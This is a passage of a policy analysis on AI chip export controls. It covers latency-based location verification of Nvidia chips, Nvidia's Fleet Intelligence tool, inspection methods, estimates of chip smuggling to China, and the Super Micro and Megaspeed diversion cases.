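The opposite argument is that denying China chips makes it race harder and cooperate less. Beijing's response to Amodei gave this argument some support. Stan reports that China's commerce ministry called his essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI." Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, told the Chinese newspaper Global Times that Amodei admits pacing will eventually need China's cooperation while asking for restrictions to slow China down.

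Xiang has identified a real conflict. Washington can try to impose a limit on China without Beijing's consent, but inspectors need that consent to enforce a joint limit. Each year that Washington denies China chips gives Chinese officials another reason to suspect that an American inspector is there to find out what to restrict next. The ministry's reaction was probably partly for show, since it treated one executive's personal essay as American policy. But the administration's own Action Plan does call for dominance, so Beijing had some basis for suspecting that motive.

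Western critics make related points. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticizes the belief that AI is a zero-sum contest in which the first country to reach something like AGI wins. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to the overwhelming American advantage that Amodei wants. He also asks which capabilities the United States is supposed to lead in, by how much and for how long. An official running a tracking program would need those answers to judge how many smuggled chips are too many.

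Astral Codex Ten questions the claim that a large lead will frighten China into catching up faster. It says that keeping a lead small now so that it can be bigger later is odd, and that anyone who wants a small lead can't consistently object to safety rules on the grounds that they might shrink it. It also expresses doubt that more American chips would dissuade China from making its own, since Beijing has long wanted to be self-sufficient.

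Later events support this last point. After Trump opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200, Beijing avoided the chip to develop its own industry, according to NDTV. If China turns down chips it could buy, the controls can't be the main reason it is building a chip industry. This is stronger evidence against the claim about racing than against the claim about cooperation, because a government that planned to make its own chips whatever Washington did could still be less willing to admit inspectors after years of sanctions.

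Denial could help bring about an agreement if the United States were willing to trade. In the example, the joint limit would let China go from 2 units to 5, and the United States could offer those 3 units in return for inspections. Without the China limit, it would have less to offer. But a promise to keep the lead "as large as possible" rules out the trade, and China would have no reason to open its data centers without getting something in return. The blogger thezvi's position in *On The Adolescence of Technology* would leave more room for a trade. He agrees with Amodei on export controls but thinks an aggressively adversarial framing is unlikely to lead to good outcomes.

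Any bargain over chips would also become entangled with other issues between the two countries. China can restrict the rare earths that American weapons makers need, which gives Washington a reason to be careful about punishing smuggling. In mid-September 2026, shortly before Xi Jinping was due at the White House, the administration had held back from tougher measures against smuggling in Southeast Asia, according to NDTV. Daniel Remler, who took part in the first US–China dialogue on AI in 2024, said leaders on both sides have to weigh AI against every other issue, from rare earths to the war in Iran. One side could easily trade away a tracking agreement for something else.

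A dialogue might get further by starting with chips that neither government wants to lose. Hendrycks and colleagues point to the Nunn–Lugar program, through which the United States helped Russia secure its uranium and chemical weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed. Washington and Beijing could agree to tell each other when many chips went missing, without disclosing how many they had. The precedent is only moderately encouraging, because Russia badly needed the help in the 1990s, whereas China doesn't need American money to guard a data center. Such an agreement would also be awkward to carry out if most of the missing chips had gone to China.

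### Could export records later support a limit?

Some people who would like an international limit support chip tracking now because they expect to need it later. Astral Codex Ten describes a key technology for monitoring a future pause: tags that would let governments track where chips are and how they are used. It says these tags would "incidentally" make smuggling easier to stop. Today's export controls already stem partly from "compute governance," the idea of governing AI through the computing power it needs, according to the Cairo Review.

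Tracking methods would carry over to a joint limit better than the records would. Inspectors who have learned to match serial numbers in Malaysia could do it in Virginia, and several years of timing signals would show how often the checks fail. But in the example, a registry built for the China limit would cover at most China's 2 units out of 12, missing those China had made itself, and none of the 10 American units, which the joint limit would cut in half. The registry also wouldn't show what any chip was doing, because Huizenga and his cosponsors dropped the study of workload verification.

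Beijing would also object to sharing its own records because, in a standoff based on MAIM, a detailed inventory of Chinese data centers could serve as a list of targets for sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that openness makes most sites safer, because a rival that can see a data center is only serving consumers has no reason to attack it. That would reassure a shopping company, but the owner of a large research cluster might still prefer to keep it off the list.

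If American officials want to keep a joint limit possible, the easiest step would be to record the serial number and first buyer of every advanced chip now, including chips sold in the United States. Manufacturers should already have most of this information, and domestic servers wouldn't need trackers. Reconstructing the records in 2030 would be much harder, after chips have been resold several times and some of their owners have gone bankrupt. American AI companies might well oppose even this step, because a domestic registry would make it easier to limit them later.

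## How a chip's location is checked

A registry shows where a chip should be, but someone still has to check that it's there. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) compares the American proposals to Apple's Find My, which locates lost phones and headphones. According to Transformer, GPS signals are too weak to get through a data center's walls and are easy to fake. Most proposals instead time how long a message takes to travel between the chip and a landmark server. IAPS judged this method less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and still precise enough for export controls.

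### From a signed reply to a distance

Nvidia puts a secret cryptographic key in each recent data center chip during manufacture. A location check using that key has four steps:

1. The landmark server sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the result.
3. The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives, then checks the signature against the chip's public certificate.
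4. The landmark converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance, which officials can compare with the registry.

The random number has to be new each time, or a smuggler could record the chip's reply and play it back later from a computer in the right country. The chip signs its reply because anyone can copy a serial number, but only a device with the secret key can sign correctly.

Light travels about 300 kilometers per millisecond in empty space and about 200 in the glass of a fiber-optic cable. The clock runs while the signal travels in both directions, so the chip can be no farther away than half the distance the signal could have covered:

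maximum distance (km) = 200 × round trip (ms) ÷ 2 = 100 × round trip (ms)

Suppose a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets a signed reply from a chip in 5 milliseconds. The chip must be within 500 kilometers, so it can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 kilometers away. A reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds, even if the cable ran straight and the chip signed instantly.

A 5-millisecond reply puts the chip within 500 kilometers of Kuala Lumpur, so it could be in Malaysia, Singapore, or parts of Indonesia or Thailand. This uncertainty hardly matters if the purpose is to keep chips out of China. The nearest large part of China is the island of Hainan, about 1,900 kilometers away, so any reply in under 19 milliseconds is fast enough to rule it out. A cautious regulator might allow 150 kilometers per millisecond instead of 100, in case part of the route uses radio, which is faster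 than fiber. The 5-millisecond reply would then put the chip within 750 kilometers of Kuala Lumpur, still far from Shenzhen.

Real replies take longer than the formula's minimum. Cables follow roads and coastlines, routers hold messages in queues, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. These delays make the chip look farther away than it is, so the landmark can repeat the test and use the fastest reply.

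Several landmarks can narrow the area further, because the chip has to be where all their circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes estimating a chip's most likely position from past delays on each route. The estimate covers a smaller area than the circles, but it can be wrong.

Even with many landmarks, timing can't always show whether a chip is where its license requires. Johor Bahru, in a part of Malaysia with many data centers, is across a narrow strait from Singapore. An extra kilometer adds only a hundredth of a millisecond to the round trip, so ordinary network delays would hide which side of the strait a chip is on. If the license specifies a particular building in Johor, someone has to check in person.

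### Why Hanoi needs its own landmark

Hanoi is about 140 kilometers from the Chinese border and about 320 kilometers from the Chinese city of Nanning. The landmark in Kuala Lumpur can't show that a chip in Hanoi is outside China. Hanoi is about 2,000 kilometers away, slightly farther from it than the Chinese island of Hainan is, so no reply from Hanoi could arrive quickly enough to rule out China.

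A landmark in Hanoi itself would help, but the time limit would have to be much stricter. The 5-millisecond reply that cleared a chip in Kuala Lumpur would leave Nanning well inside the circle of possible locations. The reply would have to arrive in under 3.2 milliseconds to rule out Nanning, and in under 1.4 milliseconds to rule out everywhere across the Chinese border.

| Landmark | Round trip | Chip is within | Could it be in China? |
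|---|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | 5 ms | 500 km | No |
| Kuala Lumpur | 18 ms | 1,800 km | No |
| Kuala Lumpur | 25 ms | 2,500 km | Yes |
| Hanoi | 1 ms | 100 km | No |
| Hanoi | 5 ms | 500 km | Yes |

The stricter limit also requires landmarks to be closer together. If cable routes are twice as long as the straight line and signing takes no time, the formula gives twice a chip's real distance from the landmark. A landmark in Hanoi could then clear only chips within 70 kilometers, while one in Kuala Lumpur could clear chips up to 950 kilometers away.

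Signing time also matters more near the border. If a chip 30 kilometers from the Hanoi landmark takes 3 milliseconds to sign, the reply takes at least 3.3 milliseconds, and the circle of possible locations grows to a radius of 330 kilometers, just enough to include Nanning. The landmark could subtract the usual signing time, but then someone cheating with faster equipment would appear closer than they are. Cryptographers have a better solution, called distance bounding. The chip answers a very short challenge almost at once, using numbers it prepared in advance, and signs a record of the exchange afterward, when speed no longer matters. It is unclear whether engineers could add this to chips already in use.

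### What a slow reply means

If a chip takes 60 milliseconds to reply to Kuala Lumpur, it is within 6,000 kilometers, an area that includes Malaysia, India, Japan and all of China. An overloaded network, a detour through another country, a firewall or a busy server could have slowed the reply. A chip legitimately in Penang with a bad connection could take as long to reply as a smuggled one in Shenzhen, so the regulator can't tell from this check whether the chip was smuggled.

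A sudden change in reply time is more informative. If a company's chips replied in 5 milliseconds every day for six months and now all take 60, an official has good reason to investigate. The company may simply have switched internet providers, so the official should first repeat the check from another landmark, then telephone, then visit.

To show that a chip has reached China, officials would need it to reply quickly to a landmark near its new location. A 2-millisecond reply to a server in Hong Kong would put the chip within 200 kilometers of the city, ruling out Malaysia. This would be strong evidence, but the smuggler would have to let the chip reply, and American officials would have to trust a server in a city under Beijing's control.

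### The tests so far

Little public evidence shows how well the method works outside the laboratory. Engineers have built what Avellar calls a rudimentary prototype for Nvidia's H100. According to Transformer, it used servers from Google Cloud Run, an ordinary commercial service, which suggests that regulators could rent many of the servers they would use as landmarks. Neither account reports how accurate the distance measurements were or how many chips failed the check despite being where their owners said they were.

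Nvidia has privately demonstrated its own location check, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* cites Reuters as saying that it is about as precise as standard internet geolocation. That is usually enough to identify a country, but it would leave a lot of doubt about which country a data center near the border between Vietnam and China is in.

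A useful public trial would put some chips at known sites in Malaysia and Vietnam, and others far enough away to stand in for smuggled ones. Its organizers would publish how many chips at the known sites failed the location check, and how many distant ones passed while their owners tried to cheat. This would meet much of the trade associations' demand for validation before any mandate. It needn't take long, since IAPS thinks Nvidia could deploy the whole system in as little as six months.

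### Inside Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia developed its own tool from a product for managing data centers. The company said in December 2025 that it was preparing software to monitor customers' AI chips, and in May 2026 it introduced the service, called Fleet Intelligence, on its technical blog (NVIDIA, 2026).

The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on its servers. The agent reads measurements from the chips and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The measurements include how busy the chips are, their power use and temperature, the state of the links between them, and any memory errors, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила платформу Fleet Intelligence для мониторинга парка ИИ-ускорителей*. A manager can use this data to find idle machines and failing parts. Nvidia doesn't charge for the service and has published the agent's code.

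Fleet Intelligence also performs attestation. The chip produces a signed digital fingerprint of the firmware it is running, and Nvidia's service compares this with the fingerprints of approved versions. If the fingerprint matches one of them and the signature is valid, Nvidia knows that the chip is genuine and that nobody has replaced its firmware. Attestation alone is not evidence of where the chip is, because a genuine chip would pass in either Shenzhen or Kuala Lumpur.

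Network delay provides the evidence of location. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), citing The Register, reports that the agent collects the delay along with its other measurements and the chip's certificate signs the whole package. In the method described above, the landmark measures the delay. If a customer's server measures it instead, the signature would show which chip the figures came from, but not whether they were accurate.

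Nvidia has not disclosed exactly how it will verify location during audits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Fleet Intelligence's documentation describes grouping equipment by physical site or cloud environment, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). An auditor should ask whether those sites come from a measurement or whether the operator typed them in.

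The tool works with three generations of chips: Hopper (which includes the H100 and H200), Blackwell and Vera Rubin. TecnoAndroid reports that only Blackwell and Vera Rubin get cryptographic attestation, which is a little odd because the independent prototype ran on an H100. The A100, from the older Ampere generation, isn't supported, although Nvidia said in December 2025 that it was exploring support for it.

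### From an optional tool to a condition of business

Fleet Intelligence was optional at first. Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that this made it a poor defense against smuggling, since an operator could decline to take part.

Nvidia made its first exception in Southeast Asia, where by early November 2026 it was requiring new cloud companies to enroll if they wanted to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to its chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On November 30, the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, began answering lawmakers' questions, Nvidia extended the requirement to "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. They will have to use the tool to verify their chips' identity and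 location for Commerce Department audits, and Nvidia will check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

Compulsory enrollment makes missing chips easier to notice. While the tool was optional, a chip could be absent from it for many innocent reasons. If a neocloud must enroll every chip it buys, Nvidia can compare its sales with the enrollments, and a company that bought 10,000 chips but enrolled 8,000 would have to account for the other 2,000.

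How well this works will depend on details that Nvidia has left open. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) reports that Nvidia hasn't given a start date, said which chip generations the rule covers or explained what will happen to companies that refuse. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* also found no enforcement procedures or penalties. Nvidia could stop supplying a company that refuses, but that may not deter a company that already has all the chips it wants.

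The tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far, which is not many given that the Trump administration authorized the sale of 70,000 to just two Gulf companies in November 2025. The new requirement also applies only to neoclouds. According to Grunewald, most smuggling starts with shell companies and distributors, which may never switch the chips on.

### Comparing signals, inspections and certifications

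A network of landmarks would be cheap by chip industry standards. Avellar estimates that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, based on 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each.

IAPS's earlier estimate was far lower, at under $1 million to set up and maintain a system for several years. It was based on "several dozen" landmarks, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). At $25,000 each, 36 servers would cost $900,000 a year, so the earlier estimate must have been based on cheaper ones. The newer figures are safer for planning and still small. If the network checked a million chips, even $12.5 million a year would be $12.50 per chip, compared with the $20,000 to $25,000 that an H100 sold for in 2024. Neither estimate includes the staff who would investigate failed checks, and they could well cost more than the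 servers.

The September 2026 study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that timing and physical inspections were the two best methods, and favored timing because it costs less. It recommends a timing system supplemented by a small number of inspections.

| | Timed signals | Inspections | Company certifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost** | Under $1 million for firmware, then $2.5–12.5 million a year for landmarks | Labor and travel for every visit | Staff time to count chips and prepare statements |
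| **Coverage** | Supported chips that are switched on and online | Any site inspectors can enter, including offline ones | Any chip whose owner will sign a statement |
| **Reliability** | Good for ruling out distant countries; a slow or silent chip remains unexplained | High on the day, if inspectors check for fakes | Depends on the company's honesty and records |

Avellar rates both timing and on-site inspections as highly effective, but considers only inspections invasive. The rating for timing deserves less confidence than the one for inspections because nobody has yet used timing to enforce export controls.

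Inspectors can look for missing chips by checking a random sample of serial numbers. Suppose a data center should have 10,000 chips and 5 percent are missing. If an inspector looks for 60 chips chosen at random from the registry, the probability that all 60 are there is 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 5 percent, so the inspector has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If only 1 percent of the chips were missing, the inspector would have to look for about 300 to have the same chance.

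The inspector also has to check that the equipment is real. A 2026 American indictment accuses three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of staging non-working replicas with copied serial numbers in place of servers already on their way to China. Avellar suggests confirming that a chip is real with cryptographic attestation from the chip while it is switched on. The two methods complement each other because the inspector knows which building the chip is in, and the signature shows that it isn't a replica.

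Officials could also ask owners to ship randomly chosen chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate, as Avellar proposes. Owners would have 24 to 48 hours, too little time to easily fetch a chip from another country. The check would also work for offline chips. It shouldn't disrupt data centers much, as they already replace faulty chips. One study of 1,056 Nvidia chips found that operators replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. But embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognize a fake, so Avellar would start with a few high-risk countries such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

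An honest company has to count its chips each time it certifies their location, while a landmark can repeat its check automatically, so certification may not be the cheapest option even though it is only a signed statement. Certification is also least reliable for the companies that most need checking. A shell company that plans to disappear risks almost nothing by making a false statement, whereas a company like Microsoft has a lot to lose.

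### Silent chips, stolen keys and older models

A chip that is switched off or offline can't reply, so timing works best for honest customers. But if 97 percent of chips reply quickly from the right region, inspectors can concentrate on the remaining 3 percent.

Supporters and researchers disagree about whether someone can make a chip look closer than it is. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, argues that a cheat can only add delay, which makes the chip look farther away. Avellar warns that unusually fast private connections can also reduce the delay. The disagreement is partly about how the check works. An estimate based on the usual delay on a route can be wrong if the chip has a faster connection than usual. The formula for maximum distance assumes a perfectly direct cable, so a better cable does not help the cheat. Regulators should therefore clear chips based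 on the maximum distance and use estimated positions only as leads.

The formula fails if an attacker controls the landmark, because the attacker can then report any delay. It also fails if someone copies a chip's secret key, because a computer in the right country could then reply in the chip's place. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that people with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key. They propose identifying each chip by the peculiarities of its hardware instead, and their method was up to 100 percent accurate in small tests. It would need to be almost that accurate on a large scale, because an error rate of one in a thousand would mean 1,000 misidentified chips in a fleet of a million. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests better physical protection for the key, which would help only with future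 chips.

Older chips will remain a gap in location checking for years. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) explains that chips already in use would need new firmware before their location could be checked. Smugglers have no reason to install it. Timing checks will therefore be most useful for newly sold chips, and many of the A100s and H100s already in circulation may never be checked this way.

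Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that tracking doesn't fit the way companies build, deploy and move chips. This is a good argument against relying on location signals alone, since a legitimate owner may move servers between sites or send them away for repair. It is less persuasive against using the signals for initial screening, provided that owners can easily update the registry and officials don't treat every discrepancy as smuggling.

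### The dispute over privacy and backdoors

Location verification reports where a chip is but doesn't switch it off. The same is true of Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia says only monitors chips and can't change how they behave.

Beijing has still treated tracking as a possible threat. China's main cybersecurity regulator asked Nvidia whether such features could act as backdoors, giving the United States hidden access to secure computers. Nvidia said its chips contained no backdoors or kill switches. Timing a chip's reply requires neither, and TRT World reports that security specialists think location can be verified without compromising the chip or customers' confidentiality. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the check would introduce no new hardware vulnerabilities because it would use attestation features that cloud companies already rely on to protect their customers. That is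 probably right about the hardware, but any new software can have bugs.

Customers have a more reasonable complaint about the other data Fleet Intelligence collects. To check location, a landmark needs only a signed reply and the time it took. Nvidia's service also receives data on power use and how busy the chips are, which someone could probably use to tell when a company had begun a large training run. A foreign cloud company might accept the location check but object to sending this other data to an American supplier. Nvidia could meet that objection by offering a version that only verifies identity and location.

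A chip's location can be sensitive, for example if its data center serves a foreign military. The simplest protection is the method's imprecision, since a circle of 500 kilometers reveals very little. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes stronger protection for future hardware: the device would measure its own distance from landmarks and report only that it was in an allowed area. But the paper notes that a landmark very close to a device can locate it quite precisely. Customers near Hanoi would have to give up more privacy than those in Kuala Lumpur, because landmarks near Hanoi have to be close to be useful.

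The hardest worry to answer is that a company able to update a chip's firmware could in principle add an off-switch later, and that the US government could order it to. The agent's published code shows only what it does today, and Nvidia's assurances cover only its current products. A buyer in Malaysia could ask for the right to refuse updates, but its chips would then miss security fixes, and Nvidia might no longer be able to verify where they were.

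## Finding diverted chips and acting on what is found

Nobody has yet used timed signals to enforce export controls, so investigators have learned about diversion mainly from customs data, sales contracts, site visits and criminal cases. Their estimates of its scale vary widely, but smuggled chips probably make up a substantial part of China's supply. In the best-known case, a BIS official saw reason to suspect the company more than two years before the bureau blacklisted it.

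### How many chips reach China

In June 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, according to CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025). They used a probabilistic model that allowed for some of the public evidence being false. That evidence included 132 listings for restricted chips that they found on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' stated stocks implied around 100,000 H100s, according to their paper for CNAS (2025). They call this data patchy and probably unreliable, since sellers can exaggerate and two sellers can advertise the same chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's figure of 140,000 falls within their range.

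The Financial Times instead examined dozens of sales contracts and company filings and spoke to people with direct knowledge of the deals. It concluded that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months of 2025, according to PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion*. A rack the size of a large suitcase sold for about $489,000, roughly 50 percent more than in the United States. At that price, $1 billion would buy about 2,000 racks, or 16,000 chips if each rack held eight. Contracts are better evidence than advertisements, but the figure is a minimum for an unusual period, when Washington was tightening its controls, so multiplying it by four would give a poor estimate of a year's smuggling.

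C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found much less because it counted only chips that the records named. C4ADS (2026) identified 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutions bought between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced $13.4 million of shipments through countries such as Vietnam and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Some of those chips may have been shipped for legitimate testing, and the count misses smuggled chips that were declared as "computer parts". The records help to identify buyers and routes, but are little help in estimating the total amount of diversion.

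Customs data can reveal larger flows when two countries record the same trade differently. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. *Geopolitics of AI*, by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, describes this gap as consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. But customs records can differ for innocent reasons, for example if one country records where a server originally came from and the other records its last port, and not every server contains restricted chips.

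Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the broadest estimate. Indictments and press investigations provide evidence that nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents had been diverted or were missing by the end of 2025. After allowing for undetected smuggling, Epoch's median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total compute, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch also says the documented chips equal roughly a quarter of the compute China bought legally or made itself, which implies about 1.2 million H100 equivalents from legal purchases and domestic production. Smuggled chips would then make up about a fifth of China's compute at the bottom of Epoch's range and well over half at the top. The upper figures depend heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected, which is very hard to estimate. Even the documented total is uncertain, because an indictment is only an accusation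 and missing chips may be in a warehouse in Malaysia rather than in China.

### From "no evidence" to "a drop in the bucket"

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence" of AI chip diversion. That November he said on television that the company had repeatedly sampled data centers around the world "and found no diversion," as quoted in The Business Times' *How did Nvidia omit and deflect on Megaspeed for a year?*

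Lava, an Israeli security firm, found 32 restricted Nvidia B300 chips on the network of a state-owned Chinese telecom company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. It found them through Nvidia monitoring software that operators sometimes leave open to the internet, but it couldn't tell which building they were in. This method can find careless owners with little effort, but a careful owner would block outside access. By October 2026, Nvidia was responding to the discovery by arguing that the amount diverted was insignificant. A spokesperson put it at less than half of one percent "in recent court cases" and called it "a drop in the bucket compared to the ocean" of compute China already has.

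Even if Nvidia's figure of half of one percent is accurate, it could amount to a large number of chips. The spokesperson said approved countries had tens of millions of its processors in service, and half a percent of 20 million is 100,000.

If Epoch is right, the documented diversion alone equals about a quarter of the compute China acquired by other means, so the claim that diversion is small compared with China's own compute is harder to defend. Nvidia also argues that Huawei's progress means Chinese buyers don't need smuggled chips, but in 2025 some of them were paying a premium of about 50 percent, which suggests they wanted Nvidia's chips badly.

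On December 3, 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*. The dispute is now about how much smuggling there is and how much of it Nvidia should have noticed.

### Relabeled chips and dummy servers

On December 8, 2025, the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation of a US-based smuggling operation. The smugglers allegedly removed Nvidia labels from $160 million worth of chips bound for Hong Kong and China, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have*. President Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China on the day of the announcement, according to The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026).

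Foreign inspections would do little to stop such a ring, which can buy chips as an American customer and has no licensed data center abroad to inspect. Investigators could use a registry to trace a seized chip to its first buyer, but only if the registry covered domestic sales. A location check doesn't depend on labels and might have detected the chips once someone connected them in China, but Huizenga's June 2026 amendment wouldn't cover chips sold in the United States.

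A much larger case followed in March 2026, when prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* reports that the alleged scheme involved about $2.5 billion worth of servers sold to OBON, a Bangkok company ostensibly building AI infrastructure in Thailand. GZERO puts the value of the servers allegedly sent to China illegally at $510 million, which may cover only part of the sales.

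OBON would have needed about 100 megawatts of data center space for its servers, and US officials say Nvidia should have noticed that OBON had far less. All of Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of operating AI data centers. Nvidia replied that a startup's growth plan in a friendly country is an opportunity, not a "red flag." A new company may order servers before its building is ready, but a seller can ask to see the power contract and ship the servers in stages as the building fills up. Checking such records could have stopped the diversion before the first large shipment, whereas signals and inspections could only have revealed it afterwards.

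Inspections did take place, but the defendants allegedly staged dummy servers for them, using a hair dryer to move serial number labels from the real servers to the dummies. In 2025 testimony to the House science committee, Allen cited an earlier case, reported in December 2024, in which smugglers copied serial numbers onto other servers after learning of a coming inspection. Unannounced inspections would have given the smugglers no time to prepare the dummies.

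The inspector also has to be honest. GZERO reports that Nvidia and Super Micro often leave customer checks to local salespeople, who have a reason to keep customers happy, and that prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers. In August 2026 Taiwanese authorities charged a group that included an Nvidia employee with smuggling 74 servers, worth roughly $40 million, to China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*. Automatic signals would help because a dishonest inspector can't make a dummy produce a genuine chip's signature.

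### Megaspeed: two years from suspicion to blacklisting

Megaspeed is a Singapore data center company that began in 2023 as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming firm. It became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia and bought roughly $2 billion of Nvidia technology. Most of the dates below come from The Business Times' timeline.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Nvidia certifies Megaspeed as a cloud partner, partly because Alibaba has committed to be a customer |
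| January–June 2024 | Megaspeed agrees to rent computing power to an Alibaba unit, which US rules then allow, and begins importing chips to Malaysia and Indonesia |
| September 2024 | A BIS official visits a Megaspeed data center in Malaysia and finds Nvidia equipment still in its boxes |
| May 2025 | The Commerce Department asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | BIS agents and Singaporean officers check Megaspeed and interview its chief executive, Alice Huang; Nvidia puts the company on its "no sell" list |
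| Late 2025 | The Justice Department, now leading the case, asks BIS to pause its work |
| November 2025 | Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary imports 17,544 more Blackwell chips |
| Early 2026 | Indonesian police search a subsidiary at the FBI's request and find server racks but no AI chips |
| November 23, 2026 | Commerce blacklists Megaspeed and six other companies |
| December 3, 2026 | Jensen Huang testifies to the Senate Banking Committee |

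After the September 2024 visit, the boxes made US officials worry that the equipment would be shipped elsewhere once the inspectors left. The officials also suspected that some chips had already gone to China, but they had no conclusive evidence. An Arabic account of New York Times reporting, *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, describes the visit. Huang testified that Nvidia made a site visit the following June and came away thinking that Megaspeed didn't want some of the boxes examined.

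Nvidia sensibly stopped selling to Megaspeed, but its chips kept reaching Megaspeed through other sellers. More than $800 million worth of technology containing Nvidia chips arrived in the eight months after the block, according to shipping records reviewed by The New York Times. Assembly partners build many of the servers that contain Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, indicated to Congress that the company "may not have communicated the sales block" to these partners.

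Publicly, however, Nvidia said in October and November 2025 that its visits had confirmed the chips were where they should be, and it didn't mention the block. Bloomberg then compared trade records with the inventory Nvidia had given the government, and found that the inventory omitted 50,000 chips sold through partners. Nvidia said it had located the missing equipment in other warehouses, but wouldn't say how much. Two of the eight data center operators Nvidia claimed to have visited told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed equipment, according to Infobae's *Nvidia sabía* (2026).

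A registry that included sales through assembly partners would have been the best way to find the 50,000 chips. Someone could have compared it with the inspectors' counts by the spring of 2025, at least six months before Bloomberg did. A location check couldn't have found the boxed chips, but if Megaspeed had been required to connect each chip within 90 days of delivery, it would have had difficulty explaining tens of thousands of missing replies. Inspectors noticed the problem first, and they could have made better use of their visit by recording the serial numbers, sealing the boxes and returning a month later. None of these methods would have flagged the computing power Megaspeed rented to Alibaba.

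Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. Citing filings with Chinese regulators, Bloomberg reports that Chinese companies linked to Megaspeed and Alice Huang installed smuggled chips at a Shanghai data center. In The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026), an anonymous Indonesian official alleges that most of the hardware went through Indonesia and much of it then went to China, perhaps by private jet. Import records show Nvidia hardware arriving in Indonesia, but there has been no public finding that Megaspeed broke the rules, according to NDTV's *Months Before Nvidia Row, US Urged Indonesia To Raid Megaspeed Unit* (2026).

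Singapore's findings are limited too. Police found too little evidence that Alice Huang had committed offenses over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but they warned her for giving inaccurate information that played down her role. Megaspeed says the inquiry ended without action against it. The home affairs ministry, however, says it is still investigating the company and six individuals, according to HeadTopics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches*.

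The case also raises doubts about the people doing the checking. Jensen Huang had an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang while Nvidia was vouching for her company. After Singaporean police detained her, he asked Teter about the detention, and Teter then called Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. In the following weeks, BIS staff had to send all requests to Nvidia through Kessler or get his approval, according to unnamed people cited in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*. Nvidia says Teter didn't know about the relationship, and BIS says it conducts all enforcement "strictly by the book." Even if both statements are true, officials shouldn't rely on a seller's own visits as their main evidence about one of its largest customers.

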